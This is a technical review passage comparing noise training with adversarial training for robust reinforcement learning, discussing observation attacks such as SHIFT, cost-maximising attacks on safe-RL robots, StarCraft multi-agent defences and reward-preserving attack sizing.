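The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into an attack. On Hopper, a version of VALT without the SA penalty kept a return above 3200 under seven of the eight attacks in the 2025 experiments. The eighth, a learned adversary trained with PPO, reduced the return to 650, while the same kind of adversary trained with SAC left it at 3244. Nakanishi and colleagues made about 70 attempts with PPO, varying the settings, and four with SAC. If they had trained their adversaries only with SAC, this policy would have looked safer than the version they recommended.

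Attacks also keep improving. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker that concentrates on the most influential readings, and reports more long-term damage than earlier attacks caused. ("Gradient-masked" refers to this selection of readings, not to misleading gradients.) The returns in the Hopper table may therefore be too high, possibly by different amounts for each method.

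### An attack that changes what the image means

All the attacks discussed so far keep every error within a small radius. On images, this limit prevents some of the most damaging changes. For example, small errors in the pixels of a car's camera image can't remove a pedestrian from the crossing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong largely because the attacks used to test them can't make changes of this kind.

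The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Trained on ordinary play, the model generates the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, each noise-removal step also shifts the image towards one that makes the policy choose an action with a low estimated value in the true state. A second network, trained to reconstruct ordinary frames, steers the image away from anything unrealistic.

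SHIFT-O bases the false frame on the true history, and might delete a pedestrian while leaving the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false frames before it, producing a consistent but imaginary sequence in which, for instance, the car has already passed the crossing. A single true frame would expose SHIFT-I, while detecting SHIFT-O requires recognizing that a pedestrian has suddenly vanished.

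Sun and colleagues tested five defences for deep Q-learning. Three of them, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, train the policy to withstand small, bounded errors in its observations. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame. The table gives average scores under attack at every step in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, and AirSim, a driving simulator. Without an attack, the undefended policy scores 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

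| Defence | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In AirSim, the three small-radius defences scored lower than no defence. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, every defence scored −20.6 or lower under both SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I, except DMBP, which scored −14.0 under SHIFT-O. Conventional attacks such as PGD were much weaker. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 30.0 under PGD with a radius of 1/255 and 29.0 with a radius of 15/255, but 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

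Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half. This claim is too strong for Freeway, where SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN still scored about 20, a little over 40 per cent below the undefended policy's clean score. The attack is also demanding, because the attacker needs the true frames in real time, the policy and its value estimates, and a separate diffusion model for each environment.

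The table does not include noise training. Random pixel noise would practically never erase a pedestrian, and neither would the small computed errors used in adversarial training, so there is no obvious reason to expect either method to protect against an attack that does. The Freeway scores suggest that small-radius training can still help somewhat, and noise training might bring a similar benefit. But if the two methods performed equally well at a radius of 1/255, we could infer very little about how they would perform against an attacker using SHIFT.

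### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison between noise training and adversarial training needs the following, and leaving any of it out can bias the result.

1. Tune the noise as carefully as the adversary. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each penalty weight they tried and kept the weight whose median policy had the highest worst-case return. A noise-trained policy needs the same kind of search over the scale of the noise and how long each error lasts. Using a single default scale favours adversarial training. Some attacks should also be kept out of the tuning, since a method tuned on the test attacks has an advantage over one that wasn't.

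2. Run several attacks and adapt each one to each policy. They should include a learned adversary and at least one other attack that doesn't use the policy's gradients, with the same number of attempts against every policy. Weak attacks favour noise training because they rarely find the unusual errors that noise training also misses. Testing only with the attack from adversarial training has the opposite effect, as the 2018 method shows.

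3. Report the worst-of-attacks return. In the 2025 Hopper results, VALT without the SA penalty averages 3010 over the eight attacks, and the version with the penalty averages 3143. Their worst returns are 650 and 2986. Averaging hides a single severe weakness, which probably favours noise training.

4. Use the same learning algorithm, the same number of environment steps and the same amount of computation. On Hopper, undefended SAC had a worst-of-attacks return of 2979, far above the 1806 of the best PPO-based defence. A noise-trained SAC policy could therefore beat ATLA without the noise having contributed anything. In 2021, ordinary PPO had 2 million steps on Hopper and ATLA had 5 million. Zhang and colleagues found that longer training didn't help ordinary PPO against strong attacks, but it might help a noise-trained policy, so unequal steps could favour ATLA. Matching only the steps still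 favours adversarial training, which does more computation per step. With equal computation, the noise-trained policy could train for longer or try more noise scales.

5. Train enough seeds and attack all of them. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 400, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 250 with five seeds per method and about 120 with 21. A real difference of 300 points could easily pass for a match with five seeds, which favours noise training. Attacking every seed is expensive. With 21 policies and 100 to 200 learned adversaries each, a single method needs between 2,100 and 4,200 adversaries. The point at which training stops should also be fixed in advance. Under RS, the best 2021 method scored 3181 on Hopper after 80 per cent of its training and 2244 at the end, so choosing the best moment for only one method would favour that method.

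6. Report the clean return of every policy. Leaving it out favours whichever method gave up more ordinary performance, which could be noise training with a large scale or adversarial training with a heavy penalty. With the largest penalty weight tried in 2021, SA-PPO's clean return on Hopper fell to 1436. Sun and colleagues' main results give a clean score only for the undefended policy, so some of the low AirSim scores may reflect defended policies that already drove badly without an attack.

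## Direct comparisons on robots, vehicles and multi-agent games

Unlike the 2021 Hopper experiments, those of Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* included a policy trained only on random noise. They trained the same algorithm on clean observations, on random noise and against two computed attacks, then attacked every resulting policy. They used five training seeds per method and tested each policy for 50 episodes per attack. Noise training reduced the worst damage in most of the six tasks. Adversarial training reduced it much further, but usually lowered ordinary performance considerably.

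The robots are a car, a drone and a four-legged ant, and each has two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for progress towards a target while staying between two boundaries and below a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for moving around a circle but must stay inside a safe zone narrower than the circle.

Each task also has a *cost*, which counts unsafe steps. A step outside the boundaries or the safe zone costs 1, and so does a step above the speed limit. Episodes last 100 steps in Drone-Run, 200 in Car-Run and Ant-Run, and 300 in the Circle tasks. Training allowed an average cost of 5 per episode. The algorithm was PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL), a version of PPO that maximises

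reward − λ(cost − 5),

and raises the weight λ when the cost is too high.

When a task measures cost separately from reward, high cost replaces low return as the main sign of harm. The worst-case measure is then the highest cost under any of the attacks tried, rather than the lowest return.

### Why a policy at its limit is easy to push over it

An attack that minimises reward has almost no effect here. It lowered the reward of the undefended Car-Run policies by 65 points and brought their cost to zero, because a slower car doesn't break the speed limit.

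Liu and colleagues therefore designed two other attacks. The *maximum-cost* attack (MC) searches within the radius for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the highest estimated future cost. The *maximum-reward* attack (MR) does the same for estimated future reward. Both work like the critic-based attack and take up to 200 gradient steps.

MR is dangerous because it can raise a policy's reward while making it break the cost limit. A policy is *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy must therefore break the limit. So if false observations raise the best safe policy's reward at all, they also make it unsafe. An operator who monitors only the reward would not notice the problem.

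When a tempting policy exists, the best safe policy also has an expected cost equal to the limit, provided it may choose at random between ways of driving at the start of an episode. Suppose the limit is 5, one policy earns 500 at a cost of 2, and a speeding policy earns 620 at a cost of 182. Using the speeding policy in one episode out of 60 gives an average reward of 502 and an average cost of exactly 5, so the first policy was not the best one allowed. The same argument rules out any other policy with an expected cost below the limit.

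The trained policies weren't very close to the cost limit. The undefended Car-Run policies averaged 0.16 unsafe steps per episode. But a car travelling just below the speed limit has zero cost and almost no room for error.

The third attack, *adaptive MAD* (AMAD), applies the MAD attack only in the 10% of states where a critic predicts the highest cost. Plain MAD attacks at every step, which can disrupt the robot's movement so much that it never gets near the danger. On the undefended Car-Run policies, MAD caused 0.04 unsafe steps per episode, AMAD caused 3.7, and uniform random noise caused 16.66.

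### Costs under attack

The PPOL-random policies trained on observations with random errors within the same ℓ∞ radius as the later attacks (0.05 for the car, 0.025 for the drone and the ant). ADV-PPOL(MC) and ADV-PPOL(MR) trained on observations altered by the MC and MR attacks, respectively, with the attack radius gradually increasing to its full size. The table gives the average cost under MC and the highest average cost under any of five attacks (random noise, MAD, AMAD, MC and MR).

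| Task | Undefended, MC | Noise-trained, MC | ADV-PPOL(MC), MC | Undefended, highest | Noise-trained, highest | ADV-PPOL(MC), highest | ADV-PPOL(MR), highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.04 | 183.78 | 0.00 | 184.08 | 183.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 79.00 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 79.00 | 33.31 | 13.48 | 6.62 |
| Ant-Run | 65.56 | 54.52 | 2.21 | 120.68 | 80.96 | 5.30 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 38.56 | 70.90 | 1.44 | 89.23 | 103.52 | 8.99 | 2.21 |
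| Drone-Circle | 24.14 | 12.90 | 0.88 | 42.04 | 32.79 | 11.16 | 12.33 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.43 | 35.69 | 1.90 | 80.59 | 54.54 | 9.00 | 5.72 |

Noise training never kept the highest cost below the limit of 5, and adversarial training often failed to do so too. ADV-PPOL(MR) stayed below the limit in three tasks, and ADV-PPOL(MC) did so only in Car-Run.

The adversarially trained policies had the advantage of facing attacks they had trained on, but that doesn't explain much of the gap. ADV-PPOL(MR) never trained on MC, and its cost under MC was at most 6.77 in any task.

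In Drone-Run, the noise-trained drones had higher costs than the ADV-PPOL(MC) drones under the MR attack (33.31 against 13.48) and the AMAD attack (31.36 against 0.00), but a lower cost under MC (0.04 against 3.00). By definition, a perfect MC attack causes at least as much cost as any other attack within the radius, so the MC search must have failed against the noise-trained drones. It cut their reward from 343 to 265, which suggests that it mostly slowed them down. The search likely failed because these drones hardly ever broke a limit during training, so the cost critic had few examples to learn from.

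The AMAD result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35.64 across episodes and seeds combined. This is larger than the average, so some episodes went very badly and others were probably fine.

In Car-Circle, noise training was worse than no defence. It raised the cost from 38.56 to 70.90 under MC and from 4.91 to 103.52, about a third of the episode, under MAD. MAD cut the undefended car's reward from 447 to 181, while the noise-trained car still earned 337. So perhaps the noise-trained car drove well enough under attack to follow the circle out of the safe zone, whereas the undefended car stopped following it altogether.

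Noise training worked against random errors, which makes it useful for a robot with inaccurate sensors and no attacker. Under uniform noise, it cut the cost from 16.66 to 1.00 in Car-Run, from 20.53 to 1.22 in Drone-Run, and from 29.56 to 2.14 in Car-Circle. The noise-trained policies stayed below the cost limit of 5 under random errors in every task except Drone-Circle, where the cost was 7.26. The undefended policies stayed below it only with the ant.

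### A steadier car that still speeds

Noise training failed most strikingly in Car-Run, where the noise-trained car was unsafe on 184 of 200 steps, although the training did make the car harder to influence. Reward in Car-Run comes mainly from distance covered, so total reward roughly measures average speed.

| Car-Run policy | Clean reward | Reward under MC | Change | Unsafe steps under MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
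| Undefended | 560.86 | 624.92 | +11.4% | 184.04 |
| Noise-trained | 557.27 | 583.52 | +4.7% | 183.78 |
| SA-PPOL | 534.30 | 566.75 | +6.1% | 13.77 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 505.76 | 552.98 | +9.3% | 0.00 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 497.67 | 549.24 | +10.4% | 0.02 |

(SA-PPOL is PPOL with the SA penalty on changes in the action.)

The attacker increased the noise-trained car's speed by less than half as much as the undefended car's. But both had started just below the speed limit, so both spent nearly the whole episode above it. The cost is the same however far a car exceeds the limit, so it does not reflect the improvement.

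An attacker could speed up the adversarially trained cars almost as easily as the undefended one. The adversarially trained cars were safe because they normally drove about 10 per cent slower, and even under attack they covered less ground than the undefended car did when it wasn't attacked. In this task, adversarial training mostly taught the policy to leave a safety margin.

Training with a lower speed limit would give a noise-trained policy a margin too. Lowering the cost limit from 5 to 0 wouldn't provide one, because the noise-trained car already had a clean cost of zero. If that car drove 5 per cent slower and responded to the attack in the same proportion, it would earn about 529 without an attack and 554 under MC. Its attacked reward would then be close to that of ADV-PPOL(MC), which had no unsafe steps, and its clean reward would be higher than ADV-PPOL(MC)'s 506. This is a rough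 calculation, and Liu and colleagues didn't test such a policy, but it would be easy to train and a demanding baseline for any task with an explicit limit.

Their theory allows for both kinds of protection. If L is the rate at which the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, one false observation can raise the expected future cost by at most

2LεC(p + γ/(1 − γ)),

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. Noise training should lower L, and keeping a distance from the limit lowers p. However, with the discount of γ = 0.995 used in the experiments, γ/(1 − γ) is 199, while p can't exceed 1. Keeping a distance therefore lowers the bound by half a per cent at most, although in Car-Run it made the difference between 184 unsafe steps and none.

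### The price in clean reward

Adversarial training lowered clean reward in all six tasks. Noise training left it almost unchanged in five.

| Task | Undefended | Noise-trained | SA-PPOL | ADV-PPOL(MC) | ADV-PPOL(MR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.86 | 557.27 | 534.30 | 505.76 | 497.67 |
| Drone-Run | 346.10 | 342.66 | 338.50 | 263.24 | 226.18 |
| Ant-Run | 703.11 | 698.39 | 699.70 | 615.40 | 596.14 |
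| Car-Circle | 446.83 | 429.57 | 435.83 | 270.25 | 274.69 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.94 | 728.62 | 599.56 | 309.83 | 358.23 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.71 | 140.10 | 197.90 | 121.57 | 123.13 |

Because of these differences in clean reward, neither method is clearly better in most of the tasks. In Car-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MC) reduced its highest cost to 9, but its clean reward was 40 per cent lower than that of the undefended policy. An operator who expects sensor noise but no attacks might reasonably prefer the noise-trained car, which had a reward of 430.

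Ant-Circle allows the fairest comparison because the clean rewards are close, at 140 for noise training and 122 for ADV-PPOL(MC), with standard deviations of 26 and 20. The highest cost was 54.54 for noise training and 9.00 for ADV-PPOL(MC). Noise training clearly didn't match adversarial training in this task, and the difference in clean reward can't explain much of the gap in cost.

On Drone-Circle, cost alone understates the damage to the noise-trained drone. Its highest cost was 32.79, against 11.16 for ADV-PPOL(MC), and it earned more than twice as much clean reward. But the MC attack cut its reward from 729 to 195, and the MR attack cut it to 165. Cost counts only the steps spent outside the safe zone, so it doesn't show that the drone was no longer doing its task.

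### The choice of adversarial method

If SA-PPOL had been the only adversarial method in the comparison, noise training could have seemed the better defence, even though the SA penalty had done well against strong attacks on Hopper. SA-PPOL's highest cost was 13.77 in Car-Run but between 56.94 and 126.30 in the other five tasks, and in each of those five the noise-trained policy had a lower highest cost. Clean rewards were similar in most tasks.

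One explanation is that the penalty rewards any steady action, including holding a car at the speed limit, where even a small disturbance can push it over.

Liu and colleagues also tried computing the penalty from the MC and MR attacks, but training sometimes failed completely. In Drone-Run, the MR version earned a clean reward of 0.3. They explain that MR finds false observations at which the policy would take highly rewarding actions, and the penalty then pulls those actions towards the less rewarding ones taken at the true observation. The failed policy had zero cost under every attack because it did almost nothing. Their safety ranking excluded policies whose clean reward was below 30 per cent of the undefended policy's, so such a policy could not win.

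### Only one scale of noise

The noise in PPOL-random was no larger than the attack radius, but the earlier calculations suggest that it should have been several times wider and that part of the error should have lasted beyond one step. So the experiment tests the simplest form of noise training and doesn't show how well a tuned version would do. Wider noise might have made the car slow down, because random errors would have pushed it over the speed limit more often during training.

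The policy's gradient can also set the scale. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues took this approach in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, on four simulated control tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. They made the adversarial error δ proportional to the full gradient of a loss on the policy, rather than using only the gradient's signs, because joint angles and speeds have no common scale. The policies needed a curriculum to converge, so the perturbations were applied more often as training went on.

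They also defined a random mode, which draws each error uniformly between −δ and δ. This sends most of the noise to the readings that matter most to the policy, which helps with choosing a scale for each reading. But the signs are still random, so the errors mostly cancel, as in ordinary noise. Because δ depends on the current policy, training in this mode falls somewhere between random noise and adversarial training, and doesn't count as noise training in the sense used here.

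Making a policy's actions more random did not protect it from attack in the safety tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a constrained version of SAC with four different weights on entropy, which measures how random the policy's actions are. In Car-Run, policies trained with the largest weight had a cost of 167.77 under the MC attack, compared with 41.89 for the smallest weight, although the policies with the smallest weight also earned less reward when they were not attacked.

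### Teams in StarCraft

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes policies trained on random noise, on FGSM attacks and against a learned adversary. Its main test is a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team of 3 to 10 units fights a team controlled by a script. Each unit chooses its own actions based on what it can see nearby. The learning algorithm, QMIX, estimates a value for each unit's actions and combines these into a value for the whole team.

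All the defences started from a QMIX policy trained for 1 million steps and continued training it for 10 million more, with five seeds. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and affected one unit at a time. FGSM moved every entry of one unit's observation by 0.1, in the direction that lowered the estimated value of that unit's action. The learned adversary, an ATLA-style network trained with PPO, also perturbed one unit at a time.

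The table gives the percentage of battles won under FGSM. The map names list the units, so 8m has eight marines on each side. Without an attack, all four kinds of team won 92 to 100 per cent of their battles.

| Map | Units in team | Entries in each observation | Undefended | Noise-trained | Trained on learned adversary | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 30 | 76.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 96.3 |
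| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 36 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 92.0 | 98.8 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 80 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| 8m | 8 | 80 | 75.7 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 96.5 |
| MMM | 10 | 160 | 83.3 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 162 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 97.0 |

Noise training helped on every map, and FGSM training helped more, but the FGSM-trained teams were tested against the same attack they had trained on. Comparing noise training with training against the learned adversary is fairer, because neither used FGSM. On four of the six maps, the win rates from these two methods differed by no more than the spread over seeds. Training against the learned adversary was clearly better on 3s_vs_3z, by 14 points, and on 1c3s5z, by about 8.

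This is some of the best evidence for noise training, but it doesn't show that noise training matches adversarial training. Only the FGSM test applied computed errors to the observations alone, and FGSM is a weak attack. The learned adversary was used only to train policies. If the teams had also been tested against a learned adversary, the noise-trained ones might have done much worse than those trained against it.

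The study also tests the teams under random disturbances, adding the same noise to one unit's observation and, on 30 per cent of steps, forcing one unit to take a random action. In this test too, the FGSM-trained teams won more often than the noise-trained teams on five of the six maps, often by small margins. On 3m, for example, they won 56.7 per cent of battles, compared with 48.7 per cent for the noise-trained teams.

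The order changed in SMACv2, a version of the game that varies the units and their starting positions between battles. Noise-trained teams did best of the three under random perturbations in all three SMACv2 scenarios, and FGSM-trained teams did best under FGSM. The difference was large with the Protoss units: noise training won 70.3 per cent of battles under random perturbations and 35.9 per cent under FGSM, while FGSM training won 48.4 and 70.3 per cent.

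### Does the number of readings predict the gap?

With this Gaussian noise, the equal-weight ratio between worst-case and random errors is √d, where d is the number of observation entries. The ratio is 5.5 on 3m, which has 30 entries, and 12.7 on 1c3s5z, which has 162. If the number of entries determined the outcome, noise training should fall further behind adversarial training on maps with larger observations.

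The FGSM-trained teams led the noise-trained teams by 10.3 points on 3m and 10.7 on 1c3s5z. The gap was largest on 3s_vs_3z, at 20.8 points, but that map has only 36 entries. It was smallest on MMM, at 4.3 points, with 160 entries.

However, this is a weak test of the prediction. The attack perturbs one unit at a time, which is a third of the team on 3m but only a tenth on MMM, so it affects a smaller share of the team where observations are larger. Many observation entries describe individual allies and enemies, and the entries for those out of sight may have little influence on a unit's action. Win rates close to 100 per cent also leave little room for a gap. A better experiment would keep the same team and task and add sensors that repeat existing readings.

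The safety tasks also don't support the prediction that noise training comes closer to adversarial training when a robot has fewer readings. Liu and colleagues don't report how many readings each robot has, but a four-legged ant has more joints to describe than a car, so the gap should have been smallest on the car. Instead, the car had the two largest gaps in highest cost between noise training and ADV-PPOL(MC), 184 steps in Car-Run and 95 in Car-Circle.

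The car's attack radius and training noise were both twice as large as the others'. The ratio between worst-case and random errors doesn't depend on the radius, but an error twice as large is more likely to push a robot past a fixed limit, and the noise-trained car had almost no room below its speed limit. In these tasks, how close the policy operates to failure seems to have mattered more than the number of readings.

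Results from a simpler game fit this explanation. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a 20-by-20 grid cooperate to collect food, and a wrong move often does little harm. With 15 agents, the undefended team still had a success rate of 92 per cent under the FGSM attack. Noise training and training against a learned adversary both raised this to 96 per cent, and FGSM training raised it to 98, with standard deviations of up to 2. Noise training did about as well as adversarial training here, but the attack did little damage even without a defence.

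### When the errors or the algorithm change

Computed errors don't always make better training material than random ones. The method proposed in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called IBAL, hides teammates from one another by setting selected entries of the observation to zero, and also replaces some actions. In one experiment, Gaussian noise or FGSM errors on the same entries took the place of the zeros during training. On 8m, the version with noise won 78.1 per cent of its test battles and the version with FGSM won 38.5. On MMM the figures were 71.9 and 77.6, but the noise result had a standard deviation of 22.1. (The paper describes the test as battles with one unit disabled, but the figures for standard IBAL are the same as its results under the interaction-breaking attack, so the label may be wrong.)

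Training with noise or small computed errors did not prepare teams for the full interaction-breaking attack. Under it, noise-trained teams won between 0 and 11 per cent of battles, FGSM-trained teams between 1 and 24, and teams trained on the learned adversary between 0 and 24. IBAL teams, which had trained on this kind of attack, won between 78 and 92 per cent. On 3m, the other three defences were within a point of each other only because they all lost almost every battle. The attack goes well beyond a small observation perturbation, since it can erase a teammate from view and change what a unit does.

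The benefit of noise also depended on the learning algorithm. On 3s_vs_3z, noise training raised QMIX's win rate under random perturbations from 61.2 to 86.0 per cent. It made little difference to MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on the same map (75.4 per cent without it and 74.5 with it), while FGSM training raised MAPPO's win rate to 95.0. On 8m, by contrast, noise training raised MAPPO's win rate from 76.6 to 97.5 per cent, slightly above FGSM training at 95.3, but raised QMIX's only from 83.0 to 85.6.

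## What adversarial training costs in learning and clean performance

Adversarial training lowered clean reward in all six of Liu and colleagues' safety tasks, while noise training left it almost unchanged in five. Part of that loss may come from the policy keeping a safety margin. But a policy can also perform worse because it never learned the task properly, which doesn't make it more robust. Noise training could do better in practice mainly because it avoids this second kind of loss.

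### When an attack leaves nothing to learn from

Errors compound in a control task, unlike in image classification, where an attack that makes the classifier mislabel an extra 1 per cent of pictures lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. If an attack gives Hopper a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, the average episode lasts about 100 steps instead of 1000, and only about one episode in 23,000 reaches the end. The policy therefore gets very little practice at anything that happens after the first second.

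Early in training, a strong attack can remove the feedback a policy needs to learn. If a barely trained policy falls after about ten steps whatever torques it tries, every attempt earns about 10 points, and the training algorithm has no basis for favoring one torque over another. Something like this may have happened to the Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues attacked at every training step in 2020, which ended up with a clean return of 6.1.

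*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) adds that an attack can trap the policy in a poor region of the task, or make the task impossible even for the best policy. Its example is a narrow bridge. If another route is only slightly worse, attacks near the bridge usefully train the robot to take that route. If the bridge is the only way across, a strong enough attack there makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the robot trains.

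Random noise does much less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same radius, so the policy can usually still learn. That advantage shrinks if the trainer increases the noise radius to imitate the worst case, since noise alone impaired learning in Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments.

The simplest remedy is to start with a weak attack and strengthen it during training. Liu and colleagues raised the attack radius gradually to its full size, and Mandlekar and colleagues made their perturbations more frequent. This gives the policy time to learn the task first. But a growing radius is still the same in every state, so an error that is harmless on open ground may be fatal on the bridge. If the schedule is fixed in advance, a policy that learns slowly also faces the full attack before it is ready.

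### Keeping part of the return within reach

The 2026 paper limits the attack by the harm it does instead of by its size alone. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return a policy can earn after taking action a in state s with no attack. Let Q_worst(s, a) be the highest it can earn against the worst attack in the permitted set, and Q_ξ(s, a) the highest it can earn against a particular attack ξ. The attack ξ is *α-reward-preserving* for that state and action if

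Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α[Q(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

If the best possible return is 3000 without an attack and 500 under the worst one, an attack with α = 0.6 must still allow a return of at least 2000. Setting α to 1 permits only attacks that don't lower the best possible return, while setting it to 0 permits every attack in the set. The limit applies to what a policy adapted to the attack could earn, so the current policy may still earn much less.

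To see how this protects learning, take a permitted set so large that the worst attack reduces every action in every state to the same minimum return, R_min. All actions are then equally bad, and the policy has no reason to prefer any of them. The harshest α-reward-preserving attack instead gives each action a value of

(1 − α)R_min + αQ(s, a).

With R_min = 0 and α = 0.6, two actions worth 3000 and 2900 become worth 1800 and 1740. The gap shrinks from 100 to 60, but the actions' ranking doesn't change.

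The best policy is therefore the same as it would be without an attack. That helps learning, but the robot never learns to take a safer route from such an attack. It can learn this only if the permitted set is small enough that some routes remain safer than others under the worst attack. The policy then switches to the safer route roughly when the improvement in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean return.

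In the earlier Hopper example, one landing has a clean return of 2000 and a worst case of 600, and the other has 1900 and 1700. Choosing the second lowers the clean return by 100 and raises the worst case by 1100. At α = 0.6, the worst case has to improve by more than 150, so the policy switches to the second landing. At α = 0.95, it would have to improve by more than 1900, so the policy keeps the riskier one.

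The paper shows the opposite failure in a small grid. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on a trap, and the attacker changes where moves lead. Planning against the full worst case produces a policy so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the policy reaches the goal.

### A critic that sets the size

Nobody can compute these best returns exactly for a simulated robot, so the method approximates them. It first splits each perturbation into a direction A, which has length 1, and a size η, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The policy then sees x + ηA, where x is the true observation.

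The direction can come from any existing attack. The main experiments use FGM_QAC, a one-step version of the critic-based attack. Another critic, trained for this purpose, chooses the size:

1. For the current state, estimate the return under 40 candidate sizes, starting at 0.3 and falling by a quarter each time.
2. Compute a threshold equal to α times the estimated return with no attack, plus 1 − α times the estimated return under constant attack at 0.3.
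3. Find the largest candidate whose estimated return is still at or above the threshold.
4. Draw the actual size at random from an exponential distribution that mostly stays below that candidate, and cap it at 0.5.

Occasionally drawing a larger attack size trains the critic on the effects of strong attacks, and it also improved the results. The critic should choose a small attack size on the bridge and a large one on open ground.

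The estimates refer to a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the best possible policy is unknown. If the estimates fall behind during training, the chosen sizes can collapse to zero or stick at the maximum. The policy may then lose its robustness or even its clean performance, which the method was designed to prevent.

### Fixed, random and chosen sizes

The policies were trained with SAC on HalfCheetah-v5, the current Gymnasium version of the two-legged runner. Each policy trained for 20 million steps without an attack and then for 30 million with one. The paper reports averages over the last five checkpoints, with 20 evaluation episodes per checkpoint and three seeds per setting.

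Policies trained at one fixed size were robust near that size but not against much smaller or larger errors. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave robustness over a wider range. Letting the critic choose the size with α = 0.6 did better still, with higher returns at every attack size in the main comparison and a higher clean return. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. (Another passage in the paper names 0.7 as the best value, and three seeds are too few to separate it from 0.6.)

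The appendix repeats the comparison using other attacks, with slightly weaker results. Policies trained for one attack size sometimes beat the α = 0.6 policy at that size, but did worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

These findings suggest that a badly chosen fixed attack size accounts for some of the clean performance lost in adversarial training. They don't show how harmful it is to attack too early, because every policy had, sensibly, been pre-trained and could already run when the attacks began. The main comparison also tests each policy against the same attack direction it trained on, and it doesn't include a learned adversary, which had exposed weaknesses in other defences that gradient attacks missed.

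### Random size is not random direction

An attack still chose the direction of the errors when their sizes were drawn uniformly, so the random sizes are not evidence for noise training. They only varied the strength of the attack. Noise is weak because its direction is random, so errors in different readings mostly cancel.

The appendix also includes an attack called RUA, which does choose its direction uniformly at random. The combinations differ in what kind of training they are:

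| Size of the error | Gradient direction (FGM_QAC, FGM_C) | Random direction (RUA) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Adversarial training | Noise training |
| Drawn uniformly | Adversarial training | Noise training |
| Chosen by the critic | Adversarial training | Neither, because only the size depends on the policy |

A policy trained on RUA with fixed or uniform sizes is trained on noise, but it has the same starting point, algorithm and number of steps as the adversarially trained policies, so it is a good candidate for a direct test.

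HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so under the linear model from earlier, a random error of a given ℓ2 length typically shifts a torque by about a quarter (1/√17) as much as the worst error of that length. Training on random directions at a size of 0.3 should therefore prepare a policy for gradient attacks of up to about 0.07. The appendix tests policies at sizes of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so the RUA-trained policy should hold up at 0.05 and fall behind from 0.1 upwards. Conversely, a policy that withstands gradient errors of 0.05 should withstand random errors of 0.2.

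*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* plots returns for all three attacks, but its discussion compares only the ways of choosing the size. The text gives no scores and doesn't report how RUA-trained policies perform against FGM_QAC and FGM_C, or how policies trained on those attacks perform against RUA. The prediction is therefore unconfirmed, but testing it would require only more evaluation episodes with existing policies.

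### Ordinary noise on an adversarially trained policy

A policy that withstands the worst error within a radius must also withstand random errors within it, because its average return under noise can't be lower than its worst-case return. But that guarantee is of little use if the worst-case return is low, and it doesn't cover errors outside the radius, which real sensors sometimes produce. A noise-trained policy may also do better under noise because it trained on noise.

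So far, adversarially trained policies have mostly done well under random noise. All five adversarially trained Hopper policies from 2021 scored higher under random noise than ordinary PPO. In StarCraft, FGSM-trained teams usually outperformed noise-trained teams under random disturbances, except in SMACv2.

Results were more mixed in a study of self-driving cars. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic. The policy's inputs are the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of six nearby vehicles. Its output is an acceleration.

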